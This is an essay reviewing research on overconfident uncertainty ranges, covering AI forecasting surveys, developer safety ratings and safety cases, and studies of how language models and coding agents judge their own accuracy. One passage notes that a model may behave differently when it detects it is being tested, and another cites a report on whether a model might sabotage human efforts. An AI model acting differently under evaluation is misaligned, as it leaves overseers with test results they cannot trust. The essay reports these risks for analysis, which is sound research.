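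The institute's survey also included a range for artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals at almost all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. Assuming it arrives this century, the median expert gave a 25% probability that it would arrive by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The middle half of the probability therefore spans 26 years. That is a wide range, but it will be a long time before anyone can check whether such ranges contain the actual date.

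Groups' median forecasts can agree closely even when the individual forecasters are unsure. The survey asked what length of programming task AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The public's median was 3 hours, the experts' 3.4 and the superforecasters' 3.5. These are medians of best guesses, so they don't measure how uncertain each person was. If a hundred people all say "3 hours, but it could be 10", their median is still 3. A model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

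### Safety ratings in place of ranges

AI companies publish a great deal about the safety of their models, but they seldom give their overall judgements as a number with a range. Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI rated models as low, medium, high or critical in each area of risk. Google DeepMind reports whether a model has reached a "critical capability level", at which it could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. In a 2025 pilot report on whether its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage human efforts, Anthropic described the risk as "very low, but not completely negligible".

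A risk rating is partly a decision, so it may not show the developer's best guess about the danger or how uncertain that guess is. In July 2025, ChatGPT agent became the first product that OpenAI treated as high-risk in biology. OpenAI called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. A developer with that policy may assign a high rating while believing that the danger is probably lower. Another developer might rate a model below its own estimate of the danger to avoid costly safeguards.

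The survey that Epoch AI analysed asked people to predict these ratings. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its cybersecurity rating from low to medium in 2025, 65% for the same change in model autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three happened. The average squared error of those probabilities is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Some forecasters had expected OpenAI to be reluctant to report higher risks, so they were predicting the company's conduct as well as its models. Nobody could score a fourth question, about persuasion, because OpenAI dropped that category during the year.

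Verbal judgements such as "very low" are even harder to score. Readers may take the phrase to mean one in a hundred or one in a million, and almost any outcome is compatible with it. Staff on the software projects also thought in words, and two-thirds of activities ended up outside ranges that they considered very unlikely to be wrong. AI developers may not be equally wrong, but this is a good reason to ask them for numbers.

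### What a benchmark's error bars leave out

Developers give numbers for individual tests, sometimes with error bars. The error bars usually measure sampling error, the chance variation from running a limited number of trials. The risk to the public also depends on how well the test resembles real use. Users may try things the testers didn't think of, or the model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

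A calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model fails 2% of its tests, and the developer is 90% sure that the failure rate in real use is within a factor of five of the rate on the test. (The calculation treats both kinds of uncertainty as bell curves on a logarithmic scale.)

| Test result | 90% range for the rate on the test | 90% range for the rate in real use |
|---|---|---|
| 10 failures in 500 trials | 1.2% to 3.3% | 0.4% to 11% |
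| 100 failures in 5,000 trials | 1.7% to 2.4% | 0.4% to 10% |

Running ten times as many trials narrows the first range by about two-thirds and barely changes the second. A developer who publishes "1.7% to 2.4%" is correct if the claim is about the test. Readers who take it as a claim about the world will either think the range is far too narrow or become overconfident themselves. METR's second experiment had the same gap between the two kinds of uncertainty, and METR told readers that the intervals left out the larger one.

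The factor of five in this example is a judgement, so it is probably the part of the safety estimate that wishful thinking can influence most. There is little to dispute about 10 failures in 500 trials, but a developer that hopes to release a model can easily persuade itself that the test was realistic and leave out the second kind of uncertainty. The published range would then be narrow because of motivated optimism. It would be just as narrow if the developer had followed the convention of reporting only sampling error, or if its staff were privately worried but its lawyers preferred the narrower range.

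Researchers could separate these explanations by anonymously asking the staff for a range that covers real use and paying them for accuracy. If the staff give a wide range, the published one reflects convention or incentive. If they give a narrow range, they believe it, and the next step is to ask people without a stake to judge the same evidence.

### Confidence in a safety case

Some developers set out their reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Here the equivalent of a range that is too narrow is too much trust in the argument. Suppose the argument implies that the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000. The developer is 98% sure that the argument is sound, and thinks that if it isn't, the chance is 1 in 100. The overall probability is

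0.98 × 0.00001 + 0.02 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00021

or about 1 in 4,800. Nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Making the argument's own estimate ten times smaller would change almost nothing, while raising confidence in it from 98% to 99% would nearly halve the risk.

This makes the two errors hard to separate in a safety case. A developer that ignores the 2%, whether out of hope or by oversight, makes both its best estimate too low and its uncertainty too small.

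### The reactor precedent

Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem in the 1970s. The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), a 1975 US government study, estimated the probability of serious accidents at nuclear power plants by working out which combinations of equipment failures and human errors could cause them. It put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year and gave error bounds for its estimates. Critics suspected that a study produced for the nuclear authorities would favour nuclear power.

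In 1978, a review group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis reported on the study to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The group couldn't determine whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it concluded that the error bounds were "greatly understated". It blamed sparse data, questionable statistical methods and the difficulty of quantifying common-cause failures, in which a single event such as a fire disables several safety systems.

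The reviewers therefore found that the ranges were too narrow, but did not find that the estimates were too favourable. This doesn't support the idea that optimism narrowed the ranges, even though the study's sponsors had an obvious interest in reassuring results. The reviewers also examined the study's methods rather than counting accidents, so their finding doesn't measure coverage.

Their approach suits AI safety estimates because it doesn't require waiting for enough disasters to calculate a hit rate. But it worked because WASH-1400 had quantified its uncertainty. If a developer calls a risk "very low" without giving error bounds, reviewers can challenge the reasoning but can't check whether the uncertainty range is too narrow.

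## Language models' intervals when no outcome is preferred

Researchers can measure how narrow a language model's ranges are when no outcome is preferred by asking it for thousands of ranges about quantities in which nobody has a stake. How narrow they are varies greatly with the model and the kind of question, so there is no single baseline for measuring how much motivated optimism narrows them.

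### Pennies in Pennsylvania

Fermi questions ask for rough estimates of quantities that hardly anyone knows, such as how many pennies would cover the state of Pennsylvania. *LLMs are Overconfident* introduced FermiEval, a test of 500 such questions from Science Olympiad, a school competition. The main results are for small, inexpensive models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models gave the bounds of each range as whole powers of ten.

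On average, the models' 99% intervals contained the answer only 65% of the time, and asking for a higher confidence level barely helped. GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained the answer 63% of the time when the model was asked for 90% confidence, 59% for 95%, and 64% for 99%.

The Winkler score shows that many of these misses were large. For a 99% interval, the score is the width plus 200 times the distance between the interval and any correct answer that falls outside it. GPT-4o-mini averaged about 238. Even if its ranges spanned ten powers of ten, their width would account for only 10 of those points. The rest implies that when an interval missed, the correct answer was on average about three powers of ten outside it, a factor of a thousand. A few extreme questions may have inflated that average, and it doesn't show whether the estimates tend to be too high or too low.

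GPT-4o-mini's stated ranges were also narrower than the spread of answers implied by its own probabilities. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next piece of text. The researchers asked the model for only the power of ten and built new ranges from the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers. These ranges contained the answer 85% of the time at the 90% level and 90% of the time at the 99% level. They contained the answer more often but were probably much wider, because the Winkler score at the 90% level worsened from 28 to 33. Still, a narrow stated range doesn't prove that the model assigned negligible probability to answers outside it.

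### The perception tunnel

*LLMs are Overconfident* proposes an explanation called the perception tunnel, which it presents as an assumption. Under this assumption, the evidence available to a model implies a distribution of possible answers, but each time the model is asked the question, it treats one continuous slice of that distribution as the whole. The slice always contains the same share of the probability, β, but its position varies at random. The model calculates the requested interval correctly within that slice.

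If the full distribution is sound, an interval with requested confidence c contains the truth a fraction βc of the time. With β = 0.65, a 99% interval contains the truth 64% of the time and a 99.8% interval 65% of the time. Coverage therefore levels off near β, however high the requested confidence.

The hypothesis also implies that asking repeatedly would reveal the missing uncertainty. For a 90% interval with β = 0.65, the slice starts somewhere between the bottom of the full distribution and its 35th percentile. The lower bound cuts off 5% of the slice, or 3.25% of the full distribution, so it falls between the 3.25th and 38.25th percentiles. Someone who asked many times and took the 5th percentile of the lower bounds would land one-twentieth of the way along that range, at 3.25 + 0.05 × 35 = 5, which is the correct percentile. The same method works for the upper bound, and it doesn't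 require knowing β.

The model's written reasoning could narrow its interval. Suppose a model estimating the number of piano tuners in Chicago begins by writing that one household in twenty owns a piano. The rest of the answer will treat that figure as settled. In another run the model might have started from one in a hundred, but no single answer includes both possibilities.

Slices at random positions make ranges too narrow even when no preference is involved, and they don't push the ranges in either direction on average. If a stake in the answer made slices from the favourable end more likely, the estimates would become optimistic, but each range would still cover the same share of the full distribution. The stake would compress the ranges only if it lowered β.

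### Asking for more or less confidence

At the high confidence levels in FermiEval, the perception tunnel is hard to distinguish from a model whose intervals don't depend on the requested confidence. Lower levels separate the two, because under the tunnel hypothesis coverage should fall in proportion to the requested confidence. *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs* (Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) tested two older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, on nearly 7,000 numerical questions, with intervals requested at five confidence levels from 60% to 95%. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained the answer, and what the tunnel hypothesis would predict at 60% given the results at 95%.

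| Questions | 95% requested | 60% requested | Tunnel's prediction for 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company finances | 21% | 17% | 13% |
| Medicine | 60% | 60% | 38% |
| General knowledge | 67% | 69% | 42% |

On medicine and general knowledge, the requested confidence made almost no difference. The perception tunnel can't explain that, at least for this model.

Bahaj and colleagues also combined the intervals from three runs, taking the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound. For 95% intervals on medical questions, this raised GPT-4o-mini's coverage from 60% to 71%. If the intervals were randomly placed slices, coverage would have risen to about 79%. The intervals therefore move between runs, but less than the hypothesis predicts, probably because a model that is asked the same question again repeats many of its mistakes.

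The paper's best-known result is that interval length had practically no correlation with the requested confidence (between −0.01 and 0.01). This is weaker evidence than the coverage figures, because the answers range from about minus 2 billion to nearly 10 trillion, and a few enormous intervals could hide a tendency for the others to widen as the requested confidence rises. Many of the questions also have a simple factual answer, such as the recommended number of doses of an oral typhoid vaccine, which is three. If a model has learned that answer, its interval need not widen at higher confidence levels.

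Even so, these results make it risky to treat the width of a single range as a measure of belief. The students who estimated programming times gave equally wide ranges whether the form asked for 50% or 99% confidence. GPT-4o-mini may likewise have given a range that looks normal for that sort of question.

The width of an interval still carries some information. Bahaj and colleagues found that intervals were widest, relative to the size of their bounds, on finance questions and narrowest on general knowledge, which matches how difficult those questions were for the models. Newer models also give wider intervals when asked for higher confidence. Qin and Andriushchenko found this when they requested 80%, 90% and 95% intervals on forecasting questions, although at every level the intervals contained the true answer less often than requested.

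They also report that models give wider ranges where their estimates are further off. This is partly because the analysis divides both the width and the error by the true value, so questions with small true values tend to score high on both.

Researchers can still test for compression by comparing the same model's ranges on the same questions with and without a stake in the answer. Narrower ranges with a stake would be evidence of compression even if the model's 90% ranges don't contain the true answer 90% of the time.

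### Population statistics

Much larger models also give ranges that are too narrow. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* tested eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 400 questions about personality, health and jobs. One question was what percentage of Germans are extremely conscientious. The researchers calculated the answers from raw survey data, so the models had probably not seen them in print. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings.

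Larger models' intervals contained the true value more often. Claude Opus 4.5's did so 42.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. But Opus's estimates were also much more accurate, with a typical error of about 23% of the true value, against roughly 90% for Haiku. Intervals around more accurate estimates will contain the true value more often even if they are no wider, so this result doesn't show that larger models are better at judging their own uncertainty.

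The researchers also varied how much reasoning the models did before answering. Across the nine models that allowed this, more reasoning produced wider ranges relative to the estimate (p = 0.001) but no significant change in coverage (p = 0.25). Some models skipped more questions when they reasoned less, which would make coverage at low effort look better than it should if the skipped questions were the harder ones. Gemini 3 Pro gave no valid answer to 21.5% of questions at low effort and answered all of them at high effort. DeepSeek's reasoning model failed on 89% of questions at low effort, mostly because it ran out of its reasoning allowance.

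Qin and Andriushchenko found that going from low to high reasoning effort on their forecasting questions raised the coverage of Claude Opus 4.5's 90% intervals from 65% to 73% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 70% to 73%, but lowered GPT-5.1's from 77% to 76%. More reasoning probably helps some models a little. A change in the amount of reasoning could also hide compression or be mistaken for it. If a prompt that gives the model a stake also makes it reason for longer, the extra reasoning alone may widen its ranges.

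The baseline depends heavily on the questions. Claude Opus 4.5 appears in both studies, and its 90% intervals for news forecasts contained the true value about 70% of the time, while its 95% intervals for population statistics did so 43% of the time. Coverage was also lower for large numbers. On the forecasting test, most models' intervals contained more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of answers above 100,000.

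Some models even give ranges that are too wide. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked six models to give a probability distribution for each of 178 statistics, such as the average funding of a certain kind of company. The estimates were about as useful as data on five randomly chosen cases. The models were too certain about company funding. If their bell curves had been well calibrated, 80% of the true values would have fallen within 1.3 standard deviations of the mean, but even the best models needed about three standard deviations to include that many. On salaries and other job data, the models were underconfident.

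*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* used job data from the same website and reports ranges that were too narrow in every subject. The two studies used different models, so the difference in format may not explain why their results disagree. But asking models for a distribution rather than two bounds could plausibly change how much uncertainty they express, as it did for people.

### Low guesses about American health

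One result in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* looks like optimism. A hundred of its questions came from NHANES, a large survey of Americans' health, and many asked what percentage of people have some condition or habit. The models' median answer was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%. Taken at face value, this means the models greatly overestimate how healthy Americans are.

A wish for good health would explain this, but so would a habit of giving low percentages. Most diseases that people write about affect a small share of the population, so a model that knows nothing specific about a disease could reasonably guess a typical figure. That would work well for rare conditions and badly for common ones, and the results fit this pattern. The models were closer to the truth than a rule of always answering 50% in 97.5% of cases when fewer than a fifth of people had the condition, but in only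 57.8% of cases when more than half did.

The same survey also provides contrary evidence. The models tended to guess too high on the health questions in *OpenEstimate*, which cover averages such as body weight and cholesterol, where a high figure is usually bad news. Those were different models, but a general wish for healthy Americans should have lowered their guesses too.

Reversing a question would be a simple way to tell whether a model is biased towards good health or just towards small percentages. One NHANES question asks what percentage of Americans have smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives. A researcher could ask the model this in half the runs and ask what percentage have *not* in the other half. A bias towards good health would make its estimates too low on the original question and too high on the reversed one, while a bias towards small percentages would make them too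 low on both.

The existing answers could also provide a rough test of compression:

1. People who haven't seen the models' answers label each question according to whether a higher true value would be good news, bad news or neither.
2. For each answer, the researcher works out how far the estimate errs towards good or bad news.
3. The researcher converts each interval for a percentage into the number of trials it implies, using the formula from the theory section.
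4. Within each model and subject, the researcher checks whether errors towards good news come with more implied trials than equally large errors towards bad news.

The third step matters because the paper measures a range's width as a fraction of the estimate. With the same amount of evidence, a range around 18% should be about 75% wider by that measure than one around 40.3%, though about 22% narrower in percentage points.

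A positive result would show only a correlation. Models may know more about some topics than others, and nothing in the original prompts gave them a reason to prefer one answer. A null result would be more useful, since it would suggest that good news doesn't narrow a model's ranges when the model has no stake in the outcome.

### The hard–easy effect

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in eleven models. They had registered their main analyses in advance. On average, the models were 88% confident in their answers and right 79% of the time. Overconfidence was greatest on hard material, such as logic puzzles from a law school admission test. On easier sets, such as science trivia,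 almost all the models were underconfident.

Their cleanest evidence comes from a test called LifeEval. Given a person's sex and current age, the model guesses the age at which they will die and estimates the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables supply the correct probability, so the researchers can make the task harder or easier without changing the subject.

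The models gave an average probability of 34.2% for a margin of one year and 80.5% for a margin of 20 years. The correct figures were 9.6% and 92.0%. If ages at death followed a single bell curve, both correct figures would imply a standard deviation of about 12 years, but the models' answers would imply about 3 years for the narrow margin and 16 for the wide one. This calculation is rough because the averages combine people of different ages, but it suggests that the models' two probabilities didn't come from one consistent distribution.

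The same models could therefore look far too certain or not certain enough, depending on the margin. A developer who asks a model for the chance that a forecast is within 10% of the actual value could have the same problem.

The five reasoning models did much better on LifeEval than the six ordinary chat models. Their average confidence was 53.5%, close to the correct average of 54.2%, while the chat models averaged 66.5% when the correct average was 52.8%. The naïve sampling theory predicts that people will judge an interval someone else has set better than they produce their own. These results are consistent with a similar pattern in models, though the life tables may have been in the models' training data.

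Researchers could easily mistake the hard–easy effect for compression. On hard tasks, a model is likely to overestimate its score and also be too sure of each answer. A researcher who pooled easy and hard tasks would therefore find excessive optimism and excessive certainty together, even in a model with no preference about the result. Testing for compression requires holding difficulty constant. Michael and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure, like the ones Moore and Healy criticized, can't separate overestimation from overprecision.

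### Models released since mid-2026

Most of these results come from models now at least a generation old. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on cause-and-effect questions about artificial data. The models could write and run code to analyse the data. Some tasks replace important variables with noisy measurements, and Leban and colleagues attribute the low rankings of GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4 26B on those tasks to intervals with poor coverage.

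Those intervals may have been too narrow or in the wrong place. If they were too narrow, the cause may differ from the one in FermiEval, because here the models calculated their ranges from data. A standard formula may include chance variation between rows of data but leave out measurement error. The error bars on safety benchmarks have a similar omission.

Newer models seem to be improving. On the more realistic of two exams, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.51 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.50, compared with 1.31 for GPT-5.5, where lower is better. The score combines errors in point estimates with errors in intervals, so, like the Winkler score, it can't show how much of the gain came from better-judged widths.

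The test closest to a developer's own forecasts is Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*. They gave eleven models the settings and the first fifth of 682 real AI training runs and asked how each run would continue. The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. For each of eight later points, a model gave a median and an 80% interval. On the smoother training curves, GPT-5.6 Sol's medians were slightly better than those of the best curve-fitting method, with a skill score of 0.66 against 0.62. (Repeating the last known value scores 0, and a perfect forecast scores 1.)

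The main comparison scores only the medians, but Zhao and colleagues released every model's answers, so anyone can calculate how often the intervals contained the result. The data include forecasts of both loss and reward. Developers want a model's loss, a measure of its errors, to go down during training, and they want its reward to go up. A forecaster biased towards successful training would guess too low for loss and too high for reward, whereas a habit of giving low numbers would lower its guesses for both.

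## Language models' judgements about favourable outcomes and their own abilities

A model may prefer the favourable answer when asked whether a business will succeed or whether its own code works, but it has no obvious reason to prefer one answer about how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Models tend to overestimate their chances of success when they judge their own work, sometimes by 50 percentage points or more. But researchers have mostly asked for a single probability, which is weak evidence of whether models' uncertainty ranges narrow as well.

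### Paired questions in OptimismBench

*OptimismBench* contains 60 short descriptions of situations from study, business, everyday life, health, public policy and work. In one of them, a student has attended most classes before an exam but finds some topics less familiar than others. The researchers asked each model how likely the student was to pass and, separately, how likely the student was *not* to pass. They asked each question five to ten times and combined the answers, in percentages, into a score called Skew:

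Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

The researchers treat a positive score as optimism and a negative one as pessimism. Of the 16 models they tested, 14 had positive scores, from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. The other two, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored −5.1 and −7.7. When control questions stated the probability, every model repeated it correctly. The scores were also stable across languages. In a comparison of 17 models in six languages, they varied 4.7 times as much between models as between languages.

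Skew therefore measures a real and consistent habit, but the habit isn't optimism. Without the brackets, the formula is

Skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

and swapping the two probabilities leaves the score unchanged.

| P(success) | P(failure) | Skew |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | +20 |
| 80 | 40 | +20 |
| 40 | 80 | +20 |
| 80 | 20 | 0 |
| 70 | 15 | −15 |

The last row is the example from the paper's abstract, in which a model gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. The formula classifies that model as pessimistic, though most people would call it hopeful.

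Skew misses optimism that raises the estimate for success by as much as it lowers the estimate for failure. Suppose the evidence supports a p% chance of success, and a model adds o points to success out of optimism, subtracts o points from failure, and adds a points to whichever outcome it is asked about. It will answer p + o + a when asked about success and 100 − p − o + a when asked about failure. These answers add up to 100 + 2a, so Skew equals 2a regardless of o. A model that gave an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of failure to projects that succeed half the time would have a Skew of zero.

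### Success and failure taken separately

Averaging P(success) with 100 − P(failure) instead removes a and keeps o. An appendix to the paper gives the separate averages for six models, from a pilot with five runs per question. The last column of the table combines the two answers in this way to give the chance of success they jointly imply.

| Model | P(success) | P(failure) | Skew | Implied chance of success |
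|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 46.7 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51.3 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47.3 |

The paper defines classical optimism as giving success a probability above 50% and failure one below 50%, and none of the six models does that. Only GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini Flash 3 gave success a higher probability than failure, by 1.5 and 2.6 points. Slightly different figures elsewhere in the paper would reduce GPT-5.4-mini's gap to 0.3 points. Claude Haiku 4.5, which the paper classes as optimistic, gave success a slightly lower implied probability than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the paper classes as pessimistic.

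Even the last column can't show that any model is too hopeful, because the scenarios are invented and have no correct answer. One describes a person two weeks into a new exercise routine. A 46% estimate that the person will keep it up is optimistic if 30% of such people do, but pessimistic if 60% do. Testing models on real cases with known outcomes would show whether they are too hopeful. A test for motive could keep the event the same and change who benefits, for example by asking how likely house prices are to fall, first for someone who hopes to buy and then for someone who hopes to sell. A habit of overrating the named outcome couldn't explain a difference between the answers, because both questions name the same outcome.

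The paper also reports a σ for each model, between 6.4 and 11.9. These values fit the spread of Skew across the 60 scenarios, although one appendix describes σ as variation between runs. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, dividing its σ of 6.8 by √60 and multiplying by 1.96 gives 1.7, which matches the published margin of error. σ is therefore not the width of any interval, though a reader could easily mistake it for the model's uncertainty.

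### Base models, chat models and a warning

The researchers also compared 11 base models, which have only learned to predict text, with their chat versions. Chat models get further training, called post-training, that teaches them to follow instructions and give answers people like.

| Family | Pairs | Change in Skew from base to chat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 5 | −5.6 to −16.2 |
| Llama | 4 | +15.2 to +40.9 |
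| Gemma | 1 | +53.5 |
| Mistral | 1 | −2.8 |

The Mistral comparison is weak evidence because only 11% of the base model's answers were in a usable format. About 60% were usable for two of the Llama base models. The consistency within the Qwen and Llama families is still decent evidence that post-training changes how models assign probabilities to opposite outcomes, and that the direction of the change depends on the training method. It isn't evidence that post-training makes models hopeful. After post-training, the probabilities that Gemma-2-2b gave to success and failure added up to 136% on average. The excess could reflect more hope, more fear or a greater readiness to agree with any suggestion, and the paper doesn't report the two probabilities separately for these pairs.

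The same problem with the formula affects a pilot study of recommendations. Seven models rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they would recommend an action, and then its alternative. Six had a negative Skew, which the paper interprets as caution. Llama 3.3-70B's score of −69.6 means its two ratings added up to about 30. It hardly recommended either action, so the score can't show that it preferred the safer one.

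Finally, the researchers warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems often overestimate the probability of good outcomes and underestimate that of bad ones, and asked it to correct for this. Its mean estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0. They concluded that the warning removed only about a third of the model's +10.0 Skew.

The trial doesn't support that conclusion. If the mean covers both kinds of question, 49.5 implies a Skew of −1, not +10. If it covers only the questions about success, the mean should be about 54. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would lower its estimates of success and raise its estimates of failure by the same amount, leaving Skew unchanged. The trial shows only that a warning lowered one model's numbers by a few points. Nobody knows whether it would also have widened the model's ranges.

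### Forecasts with both a centre and a width

In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o up to ten years of monthly returns for an unnamed share and asked for an expected return and an 80% interval. They modelled the questions on the Duke survey of chief financial officers and asked them for 10,000 combinations of share and month.

GPT-4o forecast an average return of 2.2% for the next month, but the shares returned 1.15%, and the histories it had just been given averaged 1.4%. Its 80% intervals still contained the actual return 76.9% of the time, compared with 36% for the market forecasts of the finance chiefs, who had to rely on memory. Intervals copied from the 10th and 90th percentiles of each share's history would have done only slightly better than GPT-4o's, at 79.0%.

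This is a clear optimistic bias with very little loss of coverage. Single shares often move by several per cent in a month, so a centre that is one point too high hardly affects coverage. The expected return was above the historical average, but the low and high bounds were both below the corresponding historical percentiles. Moving the whole curve upwards would have raised all three numbers, so GPT-4o seems to have answered each question somewhat separately, as Li and colleagues concluded that people do.

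Chen and colleagues attribute part of the bias to the model's tendency to avoid forecasting negative returns, perhaps because it had learned from economics texts that expected returns should be positive. This explanation doesn't require the model to prefer any outcome, and the researchers never gave GPT-4o a reason to prefer falling prices. The study is also two years old, and all its intervals come from one model.

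More recent models can give well-calibrated ranges on questions where one direction is good news. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, asked models to forecast the results of economics studies from researchers' preregistered plans. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers, all released after the compared models' training data ended. The models' 80% intervals contained about 80% of the results and were wider for effects that proved harder to predict. Calibration was much worse on Qin and Andriushchenko's news questions, where the best model's 90% intervals contained the answer 79.1% of the time.

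These forecasts would suit the previous section's rough test of compression, which compares errors towards good news with equally large errors towards bad news. Vivalt has already coded which direction of each effect counts as good, and has kept the models' responses for others to reanalyse. The test would need to hold difficulty constant, since large effects may be both more welcome and harder to predict.

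### Confidence in a model's own answers

A model might behave as though being right matters more than whether a stranger passes an exam. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested this by giving models the same answer in two positions. Chat software labels each turn in a conversation as the user's or the assistant's. For each of the four options in a multiple-choice question, the researchers put the option either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had chosen it, or in the user's message, and then asked the model how likely it was to be correct.

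They tested six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and later GPT-5.2. The table shows how many percentage points higher the models' confidence was when the answer appeared as their own.

| How the researchers measured confidence | Six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability the model assigned to the word "true" | 15.8 | 7.6 |
| A stated percentage | 18.1 | 11.2 |
| Words from "very low" to "very high", converted to numbers | 26.8 | 22.2 |

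The size of the effect varied a lot. When models stated percentages, it was 35 points for the larger Qwen model and under 2 points for the larger Llama model. It also appeared in mathematics problems and in questions without listed options. Models often defer to users, but this tendency would have produced the opposite result.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this "ownership bias". They suggest that because a model usually gives the answer it considers most likely, finding an answer in its own turn is evidence that it had good reason to choose it. This is probably a better explanation than pride. In this experiment the evidence was misleading, because the researchers had placed the answer there, but a model can make that mistake without wanting to be right. When asking for stated percentages, the researchers also varied the wording slightly, using "your answer" in one version and "the answer"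 in the other.

A researcher could separate the two explanations by telling the model that it wins a game if the answer in its own turn proves false, which would make being wrong desirable. The extra confidence should remain if it comes from inference, but shrink or reverse if it comes from a preference for good outcomes.

The researchers recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's when asking for confidence, because this improved calibration. Their main test partly guarantees that result. Only one of the four options is correct, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100% on average. The models' average totals were between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as their own, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's, so anything that lowered confidence in all the options would have improved calibration. And because an answer to a multiple-choice question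 is either right or wrong, the experiment can't show whether a model would also put a narrower range around its own numerical estimate than around one presented as the user's.

### Agents predicting their own success

Developers increasingly give long tasks to agents, which are models that work alone. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three agents attempt 100 difficult programming tasks from the SWE-bench Pro test. At several stages, they asked a second copy of the same model how likely the attempt was to succeed. The table gives the average predictions.

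| Model | Actual success | Before work began | Three-quarters through | After seeing the finished code | After looking for bugs in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

Given the finished code from one successful and one failed attempt, the models rated the successful code higher only 51% to 58% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected by chance.

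These predictions were too optimistic, not just too certain. Across models and methods, 62% of predictions for failed attempts gave a chance of success of 70% or more, while only 11% of predictions for successful attempts gave a chance below 30%. A forecaster who was merely too certain would also have been wrongly sure of failure fairly often, especially on tasks that usually ended in failure.

Wanting to succeed is one possible reason for the models' overestimates, but the study gives it little support. Kaddour and colleagues had two of the models judge their own and each other's code on 25 tasks. Both gave scores that were far too high, and both rated GPT-5.2-Codex's code about 20 points above Gemini's. On average, GPT gave its own code 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own code 72% and GPT's 91%. GPT also solved more of the 100 tasks, so the gap may reflect better code rather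 than favouritism.

The predictions also depended heavily on how the researchers asked. Claude Opus 4.5's average fell to 17%, below its actual success rate, when the researchers showed it unfinished work and asked it to consider signs of confusion. It returned to 61% for the finished code. Confidence fell about as much during attempts that succeeded as during those that failed, so the model wasn't detecting which attempts were going wrong. Telling the models to look for bugs also lowered their predictions. The drop was the same for good and bad code for GPT, but larger for bad code for the other two models, though with so few tasks this difference could be chance.

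Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested on 1,140 shorter programming tasks overestimated its chances of success. In a second experiment, they offered each model nine contracts in a row, which paid $1 for a success and cost $1 for a failure. They chose tasks so that the model had a 50% chance of being able to do each one. After several contracts, every model still predicted a success rate above 50%, even though it had failed half the tasks it had attempted.

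Some models nevertheless became more selective about which contracts they accepted. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, although its stated probability of success had fallen much less. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion. Alternatively, the stated probability may have been partly habitual phrasing, and the decision a better guide to what the model had learned. Developers could therefore learn something about a model's confidence from the contracts it declines.

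In Barkan and colleagues' third experiment, on 500 longer tasks, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. This seems to conflict with the falling confidence that Kaddour and colleagues observed. Barkan and colleagues questioned the agent doing the work, in the same conversation, while Kaddour and colleagues questioned a separate copy. Ownership bias would produce this difference in results, but the models and prompts also differed, and nobody has tested the explanation.

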